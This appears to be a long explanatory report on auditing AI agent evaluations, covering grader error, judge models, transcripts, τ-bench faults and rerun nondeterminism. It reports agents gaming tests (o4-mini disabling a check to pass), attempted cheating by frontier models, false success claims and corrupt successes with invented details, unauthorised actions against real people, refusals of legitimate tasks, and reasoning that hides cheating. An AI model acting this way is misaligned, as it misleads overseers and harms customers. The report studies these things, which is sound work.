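The grader's flags give a failure rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and only 90 of the 288 flags (31%) are correct. Successes are so much more common than failures that wrongly flagging a small fraction of them accounts for most of the flags.

The share of true failures that the grader flags is its sensitivity, s, and the share of successes that it passes is its specificity, c. If the true failure rate is p, the reported rate is

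r = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

r = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288

If the true failure rate were 10%, the same grader would report 10.8%, which would hardly change the shop's decision. But even a perfect agent would appear to fail on 2% of requests, so the company could never use this grader's raw count to show that its agent makes fewer than 1 mistake in 1,000 requests.

Someone who knows s and c can solve the equation for the true rate:

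p = (r − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

p = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction estimates the overall rate but doesn't identify which individual flags are correct.

The correction is only as accurate as the values of s and c. If the grader wrongly flags 2.5% of successes instead of 2%, the corrected rate falls from 1% to 0.4%, and if it flags 1.5%, the rate rises to 1.6%. To measure a false-flag rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, the company would need about 3,000 known successful runs. Sensitivity is even harder to measure because it requires known failures, and 200 runs at a 1% failure rate contain only about two. The company could plant mistakes for the grader to find, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

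With small samples, the formula can also give a negative failure rate. If the grader flags 2 of 200 runs, the result is −1.1%, because chance produced fewer false flags than expected. The estimate also becomes less precise as s + c approaches 1. If a grader catches 60% of failures and flags 40% of successes, the formula's denominator is 0.2, so the correction multiplies the sampling error by five. If s + c equals 1, the flags are unrelated to the failures and no correction is possible.

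Both values can also change with the system. A grader that the company calibrated on one release may misjudge the next if the answers are worded differently, and it may judge foreign-currency refunds less accurately than domestic ones. The corrected rates could then differ between releases entirely because of the grader.

When failures are rare, it is often better to have people check the flags. In the example, someone who reads all 288 flagged requests will find the 90 real failures without knowing s or c. The ten missed failures remain among the 9,712 passes. If a reviewer checks 300 of those passes at random and finds no failures, the upper bound on missed failures is 1% of passes, or about 97 requests. The shop would then know that the agent's true failure rate is between 0.9% and roughly 1.9%.

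### What agreement between raters shows

All of this assumes that someone knows the right verdict. In practice, testers usually compare a grader with human raters and report how often they agree. Suppose a member of the shop's staff and a judge model each review the same 200 runs. Each fails 20 runs, but only 10 of those runs are failed by both. They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. A judge that passed every run would also agree with the staff member 90% of the time.

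Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, if two raters gave out the same numbers of passes and failures at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judge that passes everything scores 0. Fleiss' kappa covers three or more raters. Weighted kappa is for ratings on a scale and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

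Kappa depends on how common failures are, as well as on the quality of the grader. If the grader from the previous example is compared with a person who is always right, their kappa is 0.88 when half of all requests fail but 0.46 when 1% fail, even though the grader catches the same share of failures and wrongly flags the same share of successes in both cases. A seller can therefore get a higher kappa by choosing a test set with more failures, so a buyer should ask for the full table of verdicts.

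A high kappa also doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. If the staff member and the judge both think that the policy allows refunds after 60 days when the limit is 30, they will agree on every late refund and be wrong every time. In the compression audit, two separate language-model sessions agreed on two of the recorded fields for all eleven sources that both had read. Singh declined to present this as independent confirmation, since two sessions of the same model are likely to misread a source in the same way.

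Experts don't always agree either. Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners to rate the scenarios from which the models had written their configuration files, and then compared a judge model with their consensus:

| Criterion | Agreement among the experts | Judge's agreement with their consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible in the real world | 0.391 | 0.795 |
| Contains invented details | 0.266 | 0.640 |
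| Coherent architecture | 0.210 | 0.177 |
| Relevant to security | 0.059 | 0.489 |

The two columns use different forms of kappa, so the numbers across a row aren't directly comparable. Even so, the last row shows that the experts hardly agreed at all about which scenarios were relevant to security, so the judge's moderate agreement with their consensus is weak evidence that it recognises relevance. The criterion may need a clearer definition before anyone can grade it. A company that published only the consensus would hide the experts' disagreement.

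### Whether judge models are good enough

Judge models can read thousands of long outputs, which few companies would pay human raters to do. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can competently judge work it couldn't reliably do itself, because looking for a specific behaviour in a finished text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They accept that judge models bring back some of the problems of the original test, so the judge must be evaluated too.

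Their own evaluation gives some support to both sides. They asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks had faults in the task or its answer key, and compared the results with a manual review:

| Judge model | Flawed tasks flagged, of 25 | Sound tasks flagged, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 |

Both models missed very little but raised many false alarms. At least six of the 29 tasks that both flagged had passed the manual review. The human verdicts may not be fully independent, since the reviewers started with an initial list from the judge models. A separate manual review by Amazon disagreed with them on nine of the 50 tasks. Both judge models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

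This performance is useful for a search through 50 tasks, because about three-quarters of Sonnet's flags were correct and a person can discard the rest in an afternoon. But half of these tasks were flawed. If the same error rates applied to a set with 1% flawed tasks, fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct. Testers often validate a judge on equal numbers of good and bad outputs, and a vendor that does this can't expect the same share of correct flags in ordinary use.

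Shaw concludes from the comparison with experts that judge models can be used to check facts but not to assess architecture. The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first. On invented details, the judge matched the consensus in 94.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.640. Eighteen scenarios would give exactly these figures if one side flagged two scenarios and the other flagged only one of those two. If the sample was that small, the favourable result depends on a couple of flagged scenarios.

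A judge may also give the same output different marks on different occasions. Singh gives a formula for how this affects a comparison between two versions of a system:

variance of the difference = true variance + 2 × judge variance × (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on the two versions. If the judge variance is half the true variance and the errors are uncorrelated, the total variance doubles, and the company needs twice as many items to detect the same difference. The company can measure this noise by having the judge mark the same outputs several times, but repetition won't reveal a consistent bias. Shaw notes earlier research in which models preferred their own text, and a judge with this bias could favour its maker's product every time.

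Chandra and colleagues avoided judge models. Because the same formula can be written in many equivalent forms, they considered using a language model to translate each answer into a standard notation, but decided that this would add another source of error. Instead they supplied values for the physical quantities and asked for a number, which worked for all but one of the problems. The company can check most of what matters about the shop's agent in the same way. A program can compare the amount, the customer and the date of the order with the database, and the judge model can assess tone and clarity, where an occasional error does little harm.

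### What a grading record contains

Publishing complete files lets outsiders correct a paper's description of its test as well as its scores. Shaw had published the prompts, the models' output, the raw scanner results and the analysis code, and a researcher named Lokesh Chauhan audited them without being asked. Every number was right, but the first version of the paper had said that the prompts described only what the configuration should do, when most of them also asked for a particular level of security. By Shaw's later count, 52 of the 100 prompts requested something insecure, such as an open port, and a model that followed the instruction received a security finding for it.

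After the correction, the headline result was still that the models' files had about 3.5 times as many findings per resource as files written by people. But the correction changed what this was evidence of, because only prompts that leave security open can show how careful a model is by default, and few of the prompts left it open. Nobody could have found this problem from the tables of results. On the prompts that left security open, the ratio was 4.0 by Shaw's classification and 2.5 by Chauhan's. The two agreed on 75 of the 100 prompts, and Shaw published both classifications.

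Kirgis and colleagues recommend that a test's logs include the grader's input, rubric and decision. The cases above suggest a fuller list:

| What to store | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The full output and the answer extracted from it | Find right answers that the extraction rule lost |
| The reference answer, and how its author reached it | Check the key and correct it |
| The rubric or test code | See which faults the grader can't detect |
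| The grader's version and, for a judge model, its full prompt and settings | Confirm that two scores came from the same grader, and apply it again |
| Each grader's verdict on each run, with "no verdict" as a separate value | Recalculate the score and find missing results |
| The reason for each verdict, with the passage it relies on | Check a flag without rereading everything |
| Human checks: which runs, how the company chose them, and each rater's own verdict | Estimate the grader's error rates and see where people disagreed |
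| Every changed verdict, old and new, with the date and reason | See whether corrections went in both directions |

A judge model may produce a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict, so auditors should treat its stated reasons with some caution. The reasons are most useful when they cite something the auditor can look up. For example, an auditor can verify "The agent paid order 4417 without checking the customer's identity" in a minute, while "the agent was careless" is hard to confirm or refute.

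Researchers can easily forget to record the grader's version and settings. Singh published the extracted details of every claim in the compression audit, along with a digital fingerprint of each source, so readers can check any entry for mistakes. But nobody had recorded which language model did the extraction, or its prompts and configuration. Others can repeat the work with their own model, but if their results differ, they won't be able to tell whether the model, the prompt or chance caused the difference.

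## Transcripts of how an agent reached its result

A grading record can show why the company's grader passed a refund, but not how the agent came to issue it. The agent may have looked up the order, checked the policy and paid the right amount. It may have skipped both checks and guessed the amount correctly, or paid a stranger, reversed the payment and then refunded the customer. If the grader looks only at the customer's final balance, all three runs pass. To tell them apart, a reader needs the transcript, the step-by-step log of the run.

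### What a transcript contains

Kirgis and colleagues divide a transcript into what the agent received, what it did and what it produced:

| Part | Contents | In a refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instructions, system prompt, available tools, limits | The customer's request, the refund policy, a limit of ten turns |
| Execution | The model's messages and reasoning, each tool call, and the result or error that came back | A lookup of order 4417, the order's details, the refund call, a time-out |
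| Outputs | Why the run stopped, the final submission, and the grader's input, rubric and decision | A closing message, the refund in the database, a pass |

Logs may also hold timestamps, token counts and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, 2026). The model writes its own messages and reasoning, but the software around it records the tool calls and their results. If an agent tells a customer it has checked their identity, the recorded calls show whether it did.

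It is easy to lose track of the model's inputs, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider can each add instructions. Even an error message can matter. Dubois and colleagues mention a safety test called AgentHarm, where researchers discovered only later that error messages displayed a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested.

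### What a pass or fail can hide

Agents sometimes pass a benchmark's tests by taking a shortcut. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, describes a run in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a program's internal check fail. The model disabled the check, left the bug in place, and passed the tests.

Some failures come from broken tools. In one of the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues examined, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin. They also cite a cybersecurity test on which performance improved by 10% once researchers installed missing software packages.

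A refusal can look like a lack of ability. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested nine models on cybersecurity tasks, one of them refused in at least 30% of its attempts, and each refusal counted as a failure. AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether the model could solve tasks it had never attempted. For a shop, though, a refusal to process a legitimate refund belongs in the agent's failure rate, because the agent has failed the customer whatever it is capable of. The transcript is still useful because it shows why the agent failed, and changing the instructions may fix a refusal but not a lack of skill.

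Finally, an agent can do harm on the way to a correct result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas call this a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). In runs of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, they found that Mistral-Large-3 often left the database in the required state after giving customers invented flight details or miscalculated refunds.

They gave three models four runs at each task, and a judge model, GPT-5, then read every transcript. A success survived only if the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. The results for the retail tasks were:

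| Model | Success rate | Success with no violation | pass^4 | pass^4 with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

Mistral ranks above Kimi on the usual score but below it when violations are counted. On the retail and airline tasks, 27% to 78% of each model's successes were corrupt.

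People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen judgements and about 94% of the 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks. These checks show that the judge raised few false alarms, but not how many violations it missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, and it scored best. The rule is strict too, since an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. Of the violations in GPT-5's corrupt airline successes, 35% were actions that broke policy, and most of the others were misstatements or promises the agent didn't keep. A shop might tolerate some of those, so it would need the list of violations as well as the total.

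In the opposite case, an agent announces success when the task has failed, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success. A grader that checks the database will mark the run as a failure, but only the transcript shows that the customer left believing the refund was on its way.

### Turning transcripts into evidence

Reading a few transcripts can produce a good anecdote, but it doesn't show how common a problem is. Kirgis and colleagues propose a four-step method for going beyond anecdotes.

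The tester first chooses what to test, because this determines how accurate the labels have to be. If the shop wants to know whether the agent ever pays the wrong customer, one confirmed case is enough to show that it does, so the search can flag anything suspicious and people can discard the false alarms. If the shop wants to know whether long conversations make the agent less accurate, false alarms and missed cases can both distort the answer.

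The next step is to check that the log contains everything needed for that purpose. Reviewers need the full instructions an agent received to decide whether it broke a rule, and the result of each run to connect a behaviour with failure.

The tester then writes a rubric for labelling the transcripts and checks the labels against human judgements, preferably on transcripts that were not used to write the rubric. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question and narrowing it to specific conditions while reading examples. Dubois and colleagues show why this takes more than one attempt. They first searched for refusals with words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in many ways, and some clear refusals contained none of the search words.

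Last, the tester relates the labels to the outcomes. Suppose a refund tool timed out in 40 of the company's 200 runs, and 10 of those runs failed, compared with 10 of the other 160. The risk ratio divides one failure rate by the other:

(10/40) / (10/160) = 0.25 / 0.0625 = 4

Runs with a time-out failed four times as often as runs without one. This doesn't prove that time-outs caused the failures, because complicated requests need more tool calls, which makes a time-out more likely. Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistical controls for such differences and advise against causal claims without an experiment. The company could run such an experiment by repeating the 40 tasks with a tool that doesn't time out.

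### The faulty tasks in τ-bench

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on the airline part of τ-bench, using runs by 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse, since both patterns suggest that the task is at fault. Their two judge models compared failed runs with the airline's policy and the answer key, and the manual review described earlier found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

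| Kind of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The simulated customer doesn't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | A date of birth in the key differs from the one the tool returns |

Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 across the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents passed a faulty task five times in a row only about 1.6% of the time. An airline that relied on the original figure would have blamed the agents for many of the benchmark's mistakes. It would still have had reason to worry, because the average agent failed at least once in five runs on 60% of the sound tasks.

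The corrected figure may be too high because the rubric required the judge models to dismiss any run that the benchmark had marked as a success. They could therefore find tasks where the benchmark failed good work, but not tasks where it passed bad work. Benchmarks do sometimes pass bad work, as with the idle agents in the review that Caban cites.

A team at Amazon had already found many of the same faults, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after finishing their own analysis. The two teams flagged 20 tasks in common. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, estimate that inconsistencies in the airline data capped scores at about 70%. They also judged that 31 of the 50 instructions lacked necessary detail. In one example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them. Where Kirgis and colleagues removed faulty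 tasks, the Amazon team repaired them and tested three models on both versions:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Repaired airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first, so the faults had affected the models' ranking as well as the overall level of the scores.

Kirgis and colleagues also used the transcripts to measure how often agents gave in to customers who pushed for something the policy forbids, a rate the benchmark doesn't report. The simulated customer had instructions to do this in 13 of the 25 sound tasks, and a judge model counted how often each agent granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

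GPT-4 Turbo would be a much worse choice for a shop whose customers will learn which arguments work. The fourfold estimate is rough because it rests on 13 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues present a comparison with human labels for the faulty tasks but not for persuasion.

### What government testers found

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarises its study of 6,390 runs, in which nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 each made ten attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks. The scores showed steady progress, and the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The transcripts showed that some older models made little effort. On a set of unsolved tasks, three of them spent between 20% and 60% of their messages declaring the task impossible, asking for more information or giving the user instructions. Two models used a tool in fewer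 than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn. Two others made little use of their reasoning mode, which AISI had set to high.

Some of these problems might disappear with different prompts, so the older models' scores may understate what they could do. The newest model from each developer almost never gave up in this way. AISI treated its automated labels as correct without validating them, so the percentages are approximate.

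CAISI searched its own past tests for cheating, which Hamin and Edelman define in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. They distinguish solution contamination, where the agent finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. At least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs had succeeded by cheating, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. A rate of 0.1% would barely affect a score of 90%, but 4.8% would account for almost half the successes on a hard test where agents score 10%.

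Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. CAISI (2025) had warned that cheating might become a larger threat as models improve. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, but noted that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect.

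Evaluators who find cheating in a transcript still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) handled GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs in three ways. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of what the model can do. The choice is easier for a reliability claim, which concerns success under stated conditions, because a run that broke those conditions isn't a success.

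### Whether reading transcripts is worth the effort

A company that fixes its tests may still need to read the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues accept that a properly built benchmark would make this unnecessary, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The history of τ-bench supports them, since reading transcripts helped improve it. Cuadron and colleagues found that the airline and retail faults had survived into the benchmark's second version. Sierra, the company behind the work of Yao and colleagues, corrected them in the third, and many of the corrections came from outside audits, including Amazon's.

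Others argue that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues reply that tests are meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a shortcut may not work in a different setting. An agent that copies a published answer will have nothing to copy when a real customer writes in. This reply is much weaker if the shop measures outcomes on its own requests, because a method that works there is one the shop can use. Even then, the shop has to record all the outcomes it cares about, including those that appear in the conversation but not in the database, such as a customer being told the wrong refund amount.

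Using judge models to read transcripts brings back the problem of imperfect graders. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compared a judge model with a programmed check on 99 retail transcripts. They agreed on 74%, but the kappa of 0.09 implies that they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. This shows that neither can replace the other, but not which was wrong, since they may have been measuring different things.

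Many questions can be answered without a judge model. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses an ordinary program to replay each run and check that the agent made the required enquiries before it acted, called the right tool with the right details, and produced the right change. The study found that some agents retrieved relevant information but acted without the decisive piece. The shop could use the same method to check that an identity lookup came before every refund. A judge model would still be useful for questions such as whether the agent had given in to pressure.

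The remaining objection is that reading transcripts takes time and money. A single transcript can run to dozens of pages, and CAISI warns that reading them all by hand can take too long, while spot checks may miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in 0.3% of runs, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has a 26% chance of seeing any cheating. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a judge model needs to read each log only a few times, whereas the agent has to process its growing history at every step. They expect to learn more from reading a few logs closely than from spending the same money on extra runs.

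That is plausible for a first look, but less so once the main faults are known and the uncertainty comes from having too few tasks. Readers can also choose which transcripts to read, and Dubois and colleagues suggest suspiciously short successes, runs that hit a limit, and tasks whose results vary between attempts. At five minutes each, reading all 2,000 runs in the shop's test would take 167 hours, while reading 200 failures and 100 random successes would take 25.

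A reader can start with the actions that change something, such as a refund or a cancellation, because these are the steps that cost a real shop money. They made up only 14% to 18% of the steps in the τ-bench runs that Cuadron and colleagues analysed. Each extra or missing action of this kind, compared with a correct run, was associated with 55% to 96% lower odds of success, depending on the model and the type of task. For other actions, such as lookups, the odds were at most 19% lower. The difference is partly due to the scoring, since a benchmark that checks the final database will nearly always fail a run that made an extra change.

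Transcripts don't help if people read them too late. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's own tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team investigated after noticing unusual data transfers.

### Whether the written reasoning is accurate

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not reflect what led to the action, even if it is clear and sensible. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility from faithfulness. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer.

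Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question, such as a note that the user favours one answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In one such experiment (Chen et al., 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and reported rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a keyword count, the models mentioned hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A company that stores only the final answers would therefore lose most of these mentions.

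The exact rates depend on what the researcher counts as an acknowledgement. Young cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The questions were also multiple-choice, which a model can often answer without much reasoning.

Some of the evidence on agents is more encouraging. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small models tasks in which they could move a file only if it was unlocked. With their own reasoning, the models never moved a locked file. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text written for the unlocked version, one model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and the other in 41 of 104. The models had moved files that really were unlocked about as often (45 and 41 times), so the written reasoning largely determined the action.

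Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used a poker simulator to test whether a model's reasoning, stated decision and action agree. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. The decision followed from the reasoning less reliably. In about a third of Haiku's interpretable errors, it estimated the situation correctly, restated its own rule and then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. Actions can also contradict what a model reports, as in three examples from *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), where a model moving through a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway.

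A model's written reasoning is least dependable where an auditor would most like to rely on it, such as in checking whether the model cheated. In AISI's study of cheating, models often cheated without first writing anything about it. When AISI asked them afterwards, they didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

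If an agent writes that it will skip the identity check to save time, and then skips it, an auditor has good reason to believe the explanation, but the auditor learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids training its models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions, which would make clean reasoning even weaker evidence. A shop that wants to know whether the agent checked a customer's identity should look for the lookup and its result in the recorded tool calls. If the lookup is missing, the reasoning may help explain why.

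## Repeating a test and rechecking its stored results

Grading records and transcripts let an auditor examine a test that has already taken place. An auditor can also repeat the test, or run a new one. These checks need different materials and catch different errors:

| Check | What it needs | Errors it can find | Errors it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the average | The verdict on every run, and the rule for combining verdicts | Omitted runs, arithmetic mistakes, counting only the best attempt | Wrong verdicts |
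| Re-scoring the stored outputs | The full outputs and a grader | Wrong verdicts, and failures the original grader ignored | Lucky runs, altered outputs |
| Re-running the same items | The same system, items and test setup | Lucky runs, unreported settings, outputs the system didn't produce | Flawed or leaked items |
| Testing on fresh items | A working system and new items of the same kind | Contamination, prompts tuned to the old items | Mistakes in the original report |

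Authors use "reproducible" and "replicable" for several of these checks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measures "reproducibility" by whether a published result lists the settings needed to run the test again. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for agreement between stored scores and a re-run. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020. A buyer who hears that a result is reproducible should ask what was repeated and what stayed the same.

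### The four checks on the shop's agent

Suppose the company sends the shop a file of verdicts to support its claim of 180 successes in 200 tasks. The file lists 210 tasks. The agent crashed on ten of them, and the company left those out of its count. If a crash counts as a failure, the score is 180/210, or 85.7%. The shop can recompute the score in a few seconds, but it still has to trust every verdict in the file.

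To re-score the outputs, the shop writes a program that checks who received each refund as well as the amount. It finds that the agent paid the wrong customer in eight of the 180 successes, which lowers the score on the original 200 tasks from 90% to 86%. This works only if the company stored the final state of the database. If it kept only the agent's closing messages, the program has no payments to check.

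A re-run can show whether the agent was lucky, but the shop needs to know how much luck to expect. Take the erratic agent described earlier, which has a 10% chance of failing any task on any attempt. The difference between its scores in two runs of 200 tasks has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.10 × 0.90/200) = 0.03

so the second score will usually be within 6 points of the first. The steady agent, which always fails the same 20 tasks, should score exactly 90% again. A second score of 86% is therefore unremarkable for the erratic agent, but for the steady one it means that something has changed.

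On 200 fresh tasks, both agents' scores may differ from the original, usually by no more than 6 points, because the new tasks happen to be easier or harder. A modest exaggeration is therefore hard to detect with a small fresh test. If the company had tuned its prompts on the original tasks and raised the score from a true 85% to 90%, the shop would need about 680 tasks in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to rule out that the fresh tasks were harder, for example by giving both sets to another agent not tuned on either. If that agent did equally well on both, harder tasks would be a less likely explanation for the drop.

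### Why a second run can give different answers

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Testers can also fix the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, to repeat the same random picks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling. The probabilities can also change between runs.

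A model's outputs can change when a test is repeated because computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. For example, a computer gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is more probable, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

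Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the differing answers to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and its software chooses an order of addition that suits the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the shop's agent could answer the same request differently on a quiet morning and a busy afternoon. Engineers had often blamed graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. The article rejects this explanation, reporting that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

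Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then replaced the operations that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built on this work.

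These differences can affect scores as well as wording. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models ran in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the scores of one model that writes long reasoning had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 setups. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Two models that don't write long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. When the models used 32-bit numbers instead, the variation almost disappeared for all four.

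Thinking Machines Lab quotes a sentence from that paper as an example of the explanation it rejects. The paper's measurements don't depend on which explanation is right, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the hardware and batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites other experiments in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, later ran the same texts through a small Qwen model one at a time and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and only where the top two candidates had nearly equal scores. Nothing changed when they repeated the one-at-a-time run. At a rate of 0.19%, a 500-token answer would have a 61% chance of containing at least one change, if the changes were independent.

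They also found that the effect of batching depends on text length and batch size. With texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, it had no effect in batches of 32 but altered the numbers at more than half the steps in batches of 8 or 16. A company that tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that its agent was deterministic. When they trained models to favor the top token more strongly over the second, batching changed 38.1% of answers on a set of school mathematics problems, down from 53.8%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

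Numerical variation probably doesn't explain a large gap between two models. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found similar amounts of it in different models. It mattered most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for tokens the model was nearly certain to choose or reject.

Results can also differ because the provider has changed the model, its hidden instructions or the serving software while keeping the same product name. The company can request a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one, but once the provider retires that version, the company can't run it again.

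Live tools and websites change too. If the agent reads today's date and the policy allows refunds for 30 days, the correct response to a task about an order from early September is a refund in September and a refusal in December. An agent that correctly refuses in December would fail against the old answer key. The company can prevent this by saving a copy of the database, the policy pages and the clock setting with the test. The re-run then shows how the agent handles the saved conditions, but not whether it can handle current ones.

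### A re-run compared with the stored results

Batzner and colleagues maintain a public archive that converts test results from 31 formats into one. To see how well published results hold up, they re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a testing framework developed at Stanford University, and compared the results item by item with HELM's official records. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the results mostly agreed. The exceptions had several causes:

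| Benchmark | What differed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Entity matching | The two tests had no items in common | A change in the data software had reordered the rows from which HELM picks its items |
| Synthetic reasoning | A model scored zero officially, but slightly above zero in the re-run | The official outputs were empty |
| WikiFact | About 8% of the item scores | Consistent with random sampling |

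In the first case, the tester followed the same HELM recipe but tested the model on different questions. Comparing the two averages would have hidden this. The empty outputs suggest a fault in the system that served the model, and anyone could have found them by opening the official file, without re-running the test.

Some small differences remained unexplained. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their records can reveal a mismatch but not always its cause, especially when they lack details of how the model was served. In 98% of the archive's results, the record omits the platform that ran the model. Missing details about the testing software can matter just as much. Published scores for one version of the LLaMA model on the MMLU benchmark include both 63.7 and 48.8, and investigators eventually traced the gap to different testing programs.

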